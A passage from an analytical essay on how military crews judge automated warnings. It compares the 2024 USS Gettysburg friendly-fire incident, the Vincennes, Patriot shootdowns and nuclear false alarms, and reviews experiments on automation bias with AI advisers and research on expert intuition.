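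| | Crew think IFF misses 2 per cent of replies | Crew know IFF misses half of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Crew know jets are still returning | 93 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Crew think all jets have landed | 99.9 per cent | 98 per cent |

Either false belief alone is enough to make the crew more than 90 per cent sure, so warning the new team about the IFF would have done little good unless someone also told them that jets were still in the air.

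Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the software had held up three kinds of message: IFF replies, identity reports from Link 16, and reports from operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions. If so, the three sources were not independent, because a single fault could have stopped messages from all of them. The absence of all three would then have been little better evidence of a missile than the absence of one.

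Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its investigation. The investigation confirms the problems with IFF and Link 16 but not his whole account. Navy officials did tell reporters that the IFF fault involved Aegis software and affected other ships. Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

Fatigue may have contributed, since some of the crew had been on watch for more than nine hours. Because the team had changed, this can be true only if some people stayed at their posts. The investigators wrote only that physical and psychological factors "may" have made it harder for the crew to understand events. There is stronger evidence that the new team did not know about the IFF fault than that tiredness changed anyone's decision.

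### Who spoke up

The investigators found that, despite the bad equipment, people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the mistake, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The strike group lacked what the Navy called "forceful backup", which means challenging a colleague's mistake and persisting until somebody corrects it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's systems.

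Some people did notice that the jet was friendly. Eyer's sources told him that one operator on the cruiser had received a valid IFF reply from it before the helicopter landed, and that another had recognised the jet's radar. The second operator reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer also heard that a woman on the carrier had announced over the air-defence radio that the aircraft was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

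These details remain unconfirmed, but they fit the official finding that the necessary information was available. Citing the investigation, The War Zone also reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Under the strike group's command arrangements, the Gettysburg could fire on its own authority while the admiral's staff watched and stepped in only if they disagreed. This made silence more dangerous, because the cruiser would continue unless the staff objected. For almost five minutes their watch officer neither cancelled the engagement nor told the ship to hold fire, although he and his colleagues had by then heard that it might be shooting at friendly aircraft.

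According to Task & Purpose, the investigators thought the admiral should have prevented the shot at the second jet. That may be a lot to expect. He had at most 92 seconds to learn about the first shot, understand the warnings and give an order, and he would have had to weigh the danger of stopping the ship's defences during a real attack. But a single shouted word was enough to save the third jet, and holding fire on one track need not have disarmed the ship.

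In June 1980, the duty officers resolved a similar conflict between displays within minutes by telephoning one another. In 2024, the lawyer could see friendly tracks while the cruiser's crew saw missiles, but nobody with authority acted on the difference. The 1980 officers also had an easier decision, because waiting a minute while bomber crews started their engines was much less dangerous than waiting while a cruise missile approached.

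### The verdict on the captain

The investigators placed most of the blame on Hodges. They concluded that he had little grasp of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also accepted that earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options.

Weighing lives alone would have favoured firing. An F/A-18F carries two people. If a missile would have killed 37, as on the Stark in 1987, firing is the better choice whenever the chance of a missile is above 2/39, or about 5 per cent. Even the lowest figure in the table above is well over that. The better criticism of Hodges is that he could have asked the carrier which jets were still airborne before he decided. The investigators found that there was time to check.

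The censored report does not reveal all the evidence he could have used. According to the Washington Times, the report refers to "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet slowing to land flies much more slowly than a cruise missile.

Press reports disagree on whether the Navy punished Hodges. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him of his post in January 2025, but The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. Eyer also wrote that the Navy had not fired him. Navy officers routinely use "relieve" when one captain takes over from another, so the word is poor evidence of a dismissal. Officials said they had taken action against the people involved but refused to name them or specify the penalties.

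Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to add up the risks from the strike group's poor equipment and limited training. The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), lists only the lack of joint training, backup and cohesion among the causes. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes the faults in the IFF and the E-2D's radar.

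### What recurred from 1988

American Homefront Project (2025) points out that the Gettysburg belonged to the same class as the Vincennes and carried a later version of Aegis. The human failures on the two ships were also similar. Both captains only partly understood the air traffic around them and relied on a team that could not correct them. Both crews had recently been under fire and expected more. Neither crew knew clearly which harmless aircraft were due, although the Vincennes crew had checked an airline schedule.

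In both cases, people with better information also failed to prevent the firing. Rogers fired even though an officer had suggested that the aircraft was an airliner, and the captain of the Sides kept his assessment to himself. In 2024 the warnings were more explicit, and at least one came over the radio, but the Gettysburg still fired at the first two jets.

The technical failure in 2024 differed from the one in 1988, when Aegis had the right data and the crew misread them. In 2024 the software failed to show identification replies, so friendly aircraft did not appear as friendly on the cruiser's screens. Making the display easier to read, as Crowe recommended after 1988, could not have supplied the missing replies.

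The Navy also judged the two captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, which included false reports from his crew. The later investigators measured Hodges's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers would probably have failed that standard as well, because his ship's data contradicted the reports he relied on.

After the 2024 shootdown, the Navy corrected the IFF software and introduced 15 training initiatives. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The squadron's aviators had wanted a faster response, and the investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing another shootdown. Some of the aviators' accounts reached social media months before the Navy published anything.

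## What experiments show about rapid judgment of automated warnings

The crew of the Gettysburg had faulty equipment and a new watch team, and an enemy had just attacked, so it is hard to say which of these mattered most. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same warning and change one thing at a time, although participants know that nobody will die if they get it wrong.

### How Aegis officers recognise a threat

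After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the US Navy paid for a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Navy laboratories in San Diego and Orlando ran it and built a simulator for whole tactical teams. The researchers believed that complex information systems often added to an officer's burden because the designers had ignored how people process information.

Kaempf, Wolf and Miller analysed how a ship's captain and tactical action officer assess a situation and choose what to do. When the officers assessed the situation, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved feature matching, which means comparing what they saw with events they had experienced. Another 12 per cent involved story generation, which means thinking up a new explanation for what they saw.

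The psychologist Gary Klein had developed a general theory of expert judgment along these lines, called recognition-primed decision making. According to this theory, experienced people rarely list and compare their options. They recognise a familiar type of situation, which brings to mind what should happen next and what usually works. They then imagine taking that action and go ahead if they foresee no problem. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, considered what such research implied for the design of equipment.

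If Klein is right, officers don't work out a probability of attack and compare it with a threshold, so the formula used in earlier sections is a standard for judging their decisions, not a description of how they make them. Recognition is fast enough for air defence, and it can help officers catch a machine's error, as in June 1980, when they saw that the missile counts on their screens did not follow the pattern of a real attack.

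The 87 per cent figure describes how officers assess a situation, but not how often they are right. Feature matching also fits the mistake on the Vincennes, since Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield as the airliner during an earlier battle.

Recognition is particularly risky when the familiar patterns come from exercises. Suppose, for illustration, that half the unknown aircraft in exercises are hostile, and that a certain combination of speed, course and radio silence is nine times as likely from an attacker as from a harmless aircraft. In an exercise, an aircraft that fits this pattern is hostile 90 per cent of the time. If only one unknown aircraft in 500 is hostile in service, an aircraft that fits the same pattern is hostile less than 2 per cent of the time. An officer who learned the pattern in exercises could easily feel just as sure in service.

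Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly explain that the Navy's research programme drew on decision theory to design a decision support system for air defence near coasts. The new displays, based on the analysis of officers' thinking, were meant to support the feature matching and story generation that officers already used.

Fitting a display to an officer's habits was a sensible aim, but it doesn't necessarily correct his mistakes. A display that showed only the features that matched a fighter would strengthen a wrong first impression. The crew of the Vincennes needed to see that the aircraft was climbing, which did not match.

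### When the order of the facts changes the answer

Adelman and Bresnick (1995), in *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, tested Patriot officers in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss by presenting the same information in different orders. Under certain conditions, the order changed how the officers identified the target and what action they took against it. Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, adds that the order changed the conclusions of both two-person teams and officers working alone.

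Under Bayes' rule, the order in which facts arrive does not affect the final probability if each fact changes the odds by the same factor in either order. For example, if a suspicious fact triples the odds of an attack and a reassuring one divides them by three, someone who starts at 50 per cent ends at 50 per cent whichever comes first.

People may instead move their estimate halfway towards certainty of an attack after a suspicious fact, and halfway towards zero after a reassuring one. The later fact then has too much influence, which psychologists call a recency effect. Or people may explain away the later fact, so that the first one determines their judgment, which is called a primacy effect. The table shows the estimated probability of an attack in each case.

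| Order of the facts | After the first fact | After the second, by Bayes' rule | After the second, if the person moves halfway | After the second, if the person explains it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious, then reassuring | 75 per cent | 50 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Reassuring, then suspicious | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 25 per cent |

Adelman found that officers gave more weight to earlier facts when they could explain away the latest one, and otherwise gave more weight to the latest.

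Explaining away contrary facts is close to scenario fulfilment, so the experiments support the idea that trained officers can fall into scenario fulfilment even without the noise and danger of a battle. On the Vincennes, someone who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 could explain away its civil transponder code, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent one. But the last reports that the aircraft was descending also seem to have influenced Captain Rogers, which would be a recency effect. Because both effects can be found in the same event afterwards, the theory is informative only if someone specifies beforehand which facts people will be able to explain away.

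Adelman and Bresnick regarded the different judgments as biased. That is right if the facts mean the same thing in either order, but sometimes the order changes their meaning. An aircraft that leaves an air route and turns towards a ship is more worrying than one that approaches the ship and then joins the route, so an officer who treats them differently may be judging correctly.

The finding for two-person teams suggests that a colleague would be a better check if he had not yet seen the evidence or started with a different part of it. Adelman and Bresnick planned to study whether a different display could remove the effect.

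These experiments are unusually close to the real cases because the participants were Patriot officers using Patriot simulators. However, the experiments do not explain the 2003 shootdowns very well. Those crews saw a missile symbol almost at once and had little other information, so there was hardly any sequence of facts to misjudge.

### Nine thousand people and a picture of an aircraft

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The crew that shot down the Tornado made an error of commission.

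*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how people respond to advice from artificial intelligence (AI) when they identify aircraft. It surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries. The samples represented the whole adult population except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

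The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants completed five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right.
2. They then had ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft that was partly hidden.
3. In most rounds they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers told them either that this adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training were still going on.
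4. They kept or changed their answer. In rounds without advice, the first answer was final.

The advice was right or wrong at random, so it was correct only about half the time.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice, and were more likely to if the adviser was fully tested. They followed the human most often among fully tested advisers, but preferred the AI among those still in testing.

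To measure how much people already knew about AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience in one index. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are modest, and the factors they measured explained little of why some people changed their answer and others did not.

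Changing an answer isn't in itself evidence of automation bias, because the advice may be right. Even following wrong advice can be reasonable for someone who cannot do the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would average 2.5.

Suppose a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

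b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

This is above one half whenever b is greater than a. The average participant was right 53 per cent of the time in practice. If that person assumed that a fully tested AI was right 90 per cent of the time, they would expect it to be right in 89 per cent of their disagreements, so switching would be sensible. The AI was right only half the time, but nobody had told the participants.

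The experiment shows how people use advice when they have little ability to check it. The crew that shot down the Tornado was in roughly that position. The experiment is less relevant to officers who can reliably recognise an aircraft themselves. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

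Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable group to study because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to expect those personnel to behave differently from the public. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

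There were reasons to expect either group to do better. Officers who feel pressure to decide quickly and know their own limits may rely too much on a machine. But cadets also learn about military technology and how to use AI responsibly, and they expect to use such systems in combat.

The cadets made fewer errors of commission. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

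| Measure | Matched public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592) | 3.9 per cent (20 of 516) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1 per cent | 44.4 per cent |

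The third row is the better measure of automation bias, because it includes only rounds in which the AI was wrong. It comes from a statistical model that also accounts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice, but this conclusion probably rests on a counting problem. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, which gives about 1,560 rounds with AI advice for 702 people (702 × 5 × 4/9) and about 524 for 236 cadets. The paper's counts, 1,592 and 516, are close to these totals. Since the advice was right or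 wrong at random, it should have contradicted the participant in only about half of these rounds.

The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI and the participant agreed. A participant who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as rejecting correct advice. If so, the figure of about 45 per cent greatly overstates how often people rejected correct advice.

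This problem does not explain why cadets and the public differed in following wrong advice, because the researchers counted both groups in the same way. The cause of the difference is less clear. The cadets did much better in the practice rounds, but five rounds are too few to measure ability precisely, so the model may not fully adjust for their advantage.

The groups differed in other ways. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. About 45 per cent of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small bonus on their course grade, and the volunteers may have been more interested than those who declined.

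The public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and most people still know little about AI. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because by 2025 people had had many more chances to see AI make mistakes. The cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than humans, and some of that scepticism may come from the survey date rather than their training.

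The cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as fully tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is useful if the description is accurate. But the "fully tested" adviser in the experiment was no more reliable than the other one, and the Patriot system's official status did not protect it from false tracks in 2003.

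The cadet experiment supports the older finding that people sometimes follow wrong advice even when they could check it. It also suggests that how often the general public does this may be a poor guide to how often trained officers do. Kahn and colleagues do not claim that West Point's training caused the difference, and they recommend testing older officers and soldiers from other services.

They also use the Vincennes as an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgment. But Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. The crew misread the system's data, which is different from distrusting a correct identification.

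### How far the results apply in a crisis

In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas Patriot crews in 2003 saw the computer's label first. People who have already answered may be reluctant to change their minds, while people who see a label first may never form a view of their own. Crews could therefore accept wrong labels more often than the experiments indicate. The experiments also suggest a possible safeguard in asking operators for their own judgment before showing them the computer's, if there is time.

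The aid was also much less reliable than a working military system, and a machine that is wrong half the time gives people many more chances to notice its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This makes sense, because people who rarely catch a machine in a mistake have little reason to keep checking. It also fits Hawley's criticism, in accounts of the 2003 shootdowns, that the Army trained crews to trust Patriot.

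The experiments provide little evidence on how much a few extra seconds would help. Horowitz and Kahn found that people followed advice slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time. But those rounds also showed them less of the aircraft and always came last, so the difference could be due to less time, less information or tiredness. To measure the effect of time alone, researchers would have to show people the same pictures with the same advice and change only the time limit.

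The participants had 7 or 10 seconds, compared with a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but their job was easier in other respects. They had one picture to look at and no other target to follow. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, while some of the Gettysburg's crew had been on watch for more than nine hours.

Participants also worked alone, so the aircraft experiments cannot show whether a colleague would have stopped them. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams, partly because an organisation's procedures can produce the same result as automation bias. If the rules require staff to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies, they may act on a false warning they doubt, as SAC's officers had to in June 1980.

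Neither aircraft experiment could measure errors of omission, because people could change their answer only after receiving advice. In a real crisis, such an error could cause officers to miss an attack because they saw no alarm and didn't look for other evidence. A crew that had learned to question every alarm might still make this mistake.

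## What separates the judgments that helped from those that did harm

The historical cases had real stakes, but they differed in many ways at once, as the table shows, whereas an experimenter can change one influence at a time. People rejected the warning or took no irreversible step in the four nuclear cases, and they fired in the five air-defence cases.

| Case | What was wrong | Decision window | Independent confirmation | Prior expectation | Cost of waiting | Default action | Dissenting view |
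|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, November 1979 | Computer: test data on live displays | Minutes | Satellites and radars, used | Low tension | Bombers and land-based missiles, but not submarines at sea | Hold fire | Reached the conference |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Computer: faulty chip in message equipment | Minutes | Direct sensor data, used | No sign that officers expected an attack | As in 1979 | Hold fire, but start bomber engines | Reached all the command posts |
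| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sensor and software: sunlight taken for missiles | 8 to 10 minutes for Petrov | No radar data in time | High tension, but Petrov expected a massive strike | Small against five missiles | Hold fire | Petrov told his superiors |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Identification: research rocket taken for a Trident | 5 to 6 minutes for the nearest bases | Norway's letter, which probably never reached the crews | Good relations, but planners feared a single blinding missile | Possibly radars and bases | Hold fire | Unclear |
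| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Human reading of correct data, and a misplaced IFF reply | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Another ship's radar, not used | Attack expected | Ship might be hit | Hold fire | Reached Rogers, but nobody followed it up |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Computer label, and no IFF reply | About 1 minute | None within easy reach | Missiles expected | Radar and its crew | Probably hold fire | None known |
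| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Computer label, perhaps on a false track | Seconds | A second battery agreed, perhaps because of a shared fault | Chemical missiles expected | Soldiers near the impact point | Fire once a launcher was ready | None known |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Misaligned radar, and identification | Probably under a minute | Civil flight data at headquarters, not used | American strike expected | Unknown | Hold fire | None known |
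| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and data-link faults, and human reading | Short, but long enough for a check | The carrier's information, not used | Ships already under attack | Ship might be hit | Hold fire, unless the captain ordered otherwise | Radio warnings ignored or not heard |

All the good outcomes came in nuclear crises and all the bad ones in air defence, so any consistent difference between the two settings will seem to explain the results. One such difference is that the nuclear duty officers could not fire, whereas a ship's captain both judges the threat and gives the order.

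Comparisons within a single incident are more useful because more of the circumstances are the same. The crew of the Sides correctly judged that the airliner was no threat, but the crew of the Vincennes fired on it. In 2003 one Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, and another held fire when the second jet of the pair appeared as a missile. The crew of the Gettysburg fired at two jets but held fire on a third.

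### Time and a second source

Having more time to decide is one possible explanation for the better judgments, and it fits the Patriot cases well. The crew that held fire had time to examine the flight data, while the crew that shot down the F/A-18 did not.

Having more time did not guarantee a better judgment. In November 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies in less than a minute. Rogers had more than three and a half minutes, and someone beside him could have read the airliner's altitude in seconds. The Gettysburg's investigators also found that there had been enough time to check. Extra time can even make a judgment worse. Rogers had already held fire once when false reports that the airliner was descending reached him in the last half-minute.

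The American false alerts ended when officers checked the warnings against an independent source. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons*, a 2016 Chatham House list, states that NORAD could confirm the November warning was false only because it had access to radar data. Brown's account also credits the satellites, so the officers had more than one way to find the error.

But Petrov had no such source, and in 1995 the radar that raised the alarm also provided the data that ended it. Data from a single sensor can be enough to correct a mistake if the sensor keeps collecting data that would distinguish a missile from a harmless object.

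In at least three of the five shootdowns, somebody else had information that could have prevented the mistake. The cases differ more clearly in whether such information reached the person deciding and changed his mind. This difference partly restates the outcome, since anyone who fires by mistake has missed some contrary fact. It explains the outcome only when there is a specific reason why the information did or did not reach him. For example, the American command posts had direct telephone lines and a set procedure for conferring, whereas the battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

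### Knowing the system's faults

Petrov had worked on the satellite computer and distrusted it, whereas the Gettysburg's new watch team did not know that their IFF was unreliable. These cases suggest that knowing a system's faults helps operators avoid acting on its errors.

The Patriot battalion had already seen false tracks, but its soldiers still fired on 2 April because the new track looked different. On the Vincennes, distrusting the computer more would have made things worse, because its data were correct.

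Distrust can also cause a crew to miss a real attack. The Patriot soldiers who ignored fifteen missile tracks the day after the F/A-18 shootdown were right, but they would probably have ignored a real missile too. Knowing about a specific fault is safer than being suspicious in general. A crew that knows its equipment drops IFF replies can ignore a missing reply and still take the aircraft's speed and course seriously.

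### Tension and expectation

Chatham House chose the 1983 and 1995 cases partly to see how much relations between countries matter. Relations were very bad in 1983 and good in 1995, and neither alarm led to a launch. Good relations may have made it easier to wait in 1995, but they did not prevent the alarm.

All five shootdowns happened during fighting or when people expected an attack. But other crews held fire in similar conditions. The Sides was in the same waters as the Vincennes, and the Patriot crew that held fire was in the same war as those that fired. People can also misjudge a threat when they expect peace. The officer on the Stark delayed a warning because he thought the Iraqi fighter might turn away.

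People's ideas of what an attack would look like explain their judgments better than the general level of tension does. Both Petrov and the Vincennes crew rejected their computer's information partly because it conflicted with their beliefs about the enemy, but Petrov's computer was wrong and the Vincennes's was right. The popular contrast, in which Petrov reasoned while the crew saw what they expected to see, is therefore misleading.

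Petrov and the Vincennes crew used their expectations differently. Petrov expected hundreds of missiles, so a report of five made him doubt the alarm. The Vincennes crew expected a fighter to attack, and some of them reported that the aircraft was descending, which the ship's data contradicted. The crew could also have checked more easily than Petrov, because their consoles showed the correct altitude.

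Expectations about what an attack would look like help in judging a warning only if real attacks would match them. The simulation in November 1979 matched what officers expected, so they could only identify it as false by checking the sensors. Applied in 1995, Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a few missiles would have led to the right judgment, but it would also have led officers to dismiss the blinding attack that Russian planners feared.

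### Steps that people can take back

In the American false alerts, reversible steps kept mistakes from causing serious harm but did not improve anyone's judgment. SAC started its bombers' engines on false warnings twice in four days.

Air-defence crews can take reversible steps too, but these did not prevent the shootdowns. The Vincennes sent repeated radio warnings, and the airliner's silence became one of Rogers's reasons for firing. In the F/A-18 case, the order to bring launchers to ready was meant as a precaution, but it caused a launch because the system was in automatic mode. A precaution helps only if the person ordering it knows how the equipment will respond and if it leaves time for a reply that would settle the question.

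### What waiting would have cost

In the threshold rule, a nuclear power's loss from not firing during a real attack is only the extra harm from firing later instead of at once. The earlier example put this at half the loss from a mistaken launch, so firing required a two-thirds chance of attack. If most of its forces would survive the attack, the loss from waiting might be only a twentieth of the loss from a mistaken launch. The threshold then rises to 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

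Starting the bombers' engines also makes waiting less dangerous, because more bombers would escape an attack. The Soviet preliminary command had a similar effect, since a reserve post could order retaliation even if an attack killed the leaders. Waiting was therefore less dangerous than the short flight times suggest. But leaders may not have believed this, and Blair thought that Russia in 1995 depended on launching quickly.

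A ship that waits may be hit. Even so, its captain can often choose to make a quick check first instead of firing at once. Let q be the chance that the check would expose a false alarm, and d the chance that the delay would let through an attack that an immediate shot would have stopped. If the check never makes a real attack look false, checking first is better when

(1 − p) × q × C_false > p × d × C_miss.

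Suppose that checking the airliner's altitude had an 80 per cent chance of exposing the mistake, and that the few seconds it took raised the risk of a successful attack by 5 percentage points. With 290 lives on the aircraft and 300 at risk on the ship, Rogers should have checked unless he was more than 94 per cent sure that the aircraft was attacking. If an attack would have killed 37 people, as the one on the Stark did, the threshold rises to 99 per cent.

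The result is very different for the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18. A check might have had a 20 per cent chance of working, and the delay might have had a 90 per cent chance of letting through a real missile that would kill 100 people. With those figures, checking to protect one pilot made sense only if the chance of a real missile was below 0.2 per cent.

Whether the Gettysburg should have checked before firing depends largely on how dangerous a delay would have been. If a call to the carrier had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a mistake, and the loss was two lives on the jet against 37 on the ship, the value of calling can be worked out for different levels of danger. If the delay added 30 percentage points to the risk of losing the ship to a real missile, calling was worthwhile only if the chance of a missile was below 14 per cent. If it added 1 point, calling was worthwhile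 if that chance was below 83 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the investigators' finding that there was time to check matters so much to their judgment of Hodges.

The risk of waiting also helps to explain why crews in the same incident acted differently. The Sides and the southern Patriot battery were in less danger than the units that fired, so waiting was less risky for their crews. The Gettysburg's crew spared the third jet after somebody shouted "abort" and, this time, the others listened. The risk of waiting does not explain that decision, since the apparent danger had hardly changed.

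### When intuition deserves trust

Chatham House's *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (2022) recommends balancing intuition with reason and logic. This leaves open when an officer should trust his intuition. Kahneman and Klein tried to answer that question for professionals in general in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the training results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had formed his more favourable view of experts by studying fire commanders. The two men expected to disagree, but they arrived at the same conditions for trusting expert intuition.

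People develop reliable intuition when their work offers valid cues and they have practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback. Nurses caring for newborns, for example, learned to detect dangerous infections before blood tests showed them. The cues need not be certain. Kahneman and Klein describe both poker and war as activities in which good moves improve the odds but don't guarantee success.

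They warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is weak. This fits Rogers's list of reasons for firing and the Patriot operators' growing confidence when a second battery agreed with the first.

The American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 came closest to meeting the conditions. They held nearly seven routine conferences a day, and within about half an hour they could be sure whether an attack had arrived. This gave them good practice in recognising harmless events, such as Soviet test launches, but they had much less practice with equipment faults. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or communications device might send false data two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these faults before June 1980. If five crews shared the watch, each would have seen about one such fault every two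 years.

Nobody on duty had seen a nuclear attack, so they could not have learned from experience what one looked like. But Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that something does not fit a familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise, and the American officers did this in June 1980 when they noticed that the missile counts seemed random.

Petrov met the conditions for part of his job. He had watched many American test launches and worked on the computer's faults, so his doubts about the picture and the software deserved some trust. He could never have had feedback on his belief about how the United States would start a war, so that belief did not deserve trust. Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at only some parts of a job fractionated expertise, and warn that people find it hard to tell where their own skill ends.

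According to Chatham House, Blair thought Petrov did well because the military had not trained him to tick boxes and accept the computer's conclusion. Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful under the strain of a real attack, but doubted that they could cover every situation. Kahneman and Klein's conditions favour a checklist where officers have had little feedback, provided that it includes looking at other evidence. SAC's rules did not include this step until after June 1980.

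The air-defence crews had worse opportunities to learn, because the Patriot crews practised mainly fixed drills and the Gettysburg had trained little with its carrier. Crews could also learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and infected them. A ship's crew might similarly challenge an aircraft, see it turn away and conclude that they had prevented an attack, although the pilot had never intended one.

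A president would have had even less practice than a duty officer. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* says that leaders of highly personal regimes are freer to act on their biases, including overconfidence.

### A rule that would have been right every time

The four nuclear alarms in these cases were all false, so an officer who never believed an alarm would have been right each time. He would also have been right at all 999 conferences on possible threats that Marsh counted. This officer would miss every real attack, but judged only by results, he looks better than one who correctly judged nine in ten false alarms and nine in ten real attacks. The second officer would have had only a 66 per cent chance of getting all four cases right (0.9 to the fourth power).

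The nuclear record cannot prove good judgment, because it shows that people rejected false alarms but not how often they would miss a real attack. Studying more false alarms would not reveal that rate.

We can still test the officers' reasons by asking whether they would have led to a different conclusion in a real attack. The lack of any miss

iles detected by working satellites and radars passes this test, because those sensors would have picked up a mass attack. The path of the Norwegian rocket also passes, except in the case of a missile meant to explode high above the Earth. Petrov's point that operators saw no missile trails passes if they could see well enough, but his reasoning from the number of missiles would have led him to dismiss a small attack.

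The test depends on what officers said afterwards about their reasons. It cannot show whether they would have accepted clear evidence of an attack or looked for a technical fault instead. Exercises could provide some evidence, but officers who know they are in an exercise expect an attack.

In air defence, unlike in nuclear warning, some of the attacks have been real. A captain who never fired would have spared Iran Air Flight 655, but he would also have let missiles through. In 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not fire on an approaching Iraqi aircraft, and two missiles from it killed 37 of them.

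### Famous cases and hindsight

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. Shooting down an airliner makes the news, but correctly holding fire usually does not. The nuclear record has a different bias because governments can keep false alarms secret, as Moscow did for years after 1983. Andrew Bennett, who has written about using case studies to assess nuclear risk, points out that the list of known close calls is biased and incomplete because some data are classified. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the danger.

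Counting all the false warnings makes the contrast between nuclear and air-defence crews less certain. Patriot crews fired on two false tracks in 2003, out of an assumed total of 300, while nobody fired after any of Marsh's 999 conferences. If every warning in both groups had carried the same risk of a mistaken shot, there would have been about a 1 in 19 chance that both shots were at Patriot tracks. This is some evidence that the groups differed, but it doesn't necessarily show that the nuclear duty officers had better judgment, because they had no weapons to fire.

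Hindsight makes mistakes look easier to avoid. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons, because people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain. Investigators of a shootdown already know the outcome, so they may find warning signs that were hard to pick out at the time. Hindsight also makes the clues that the nuclear alarms were false seem more obvious.

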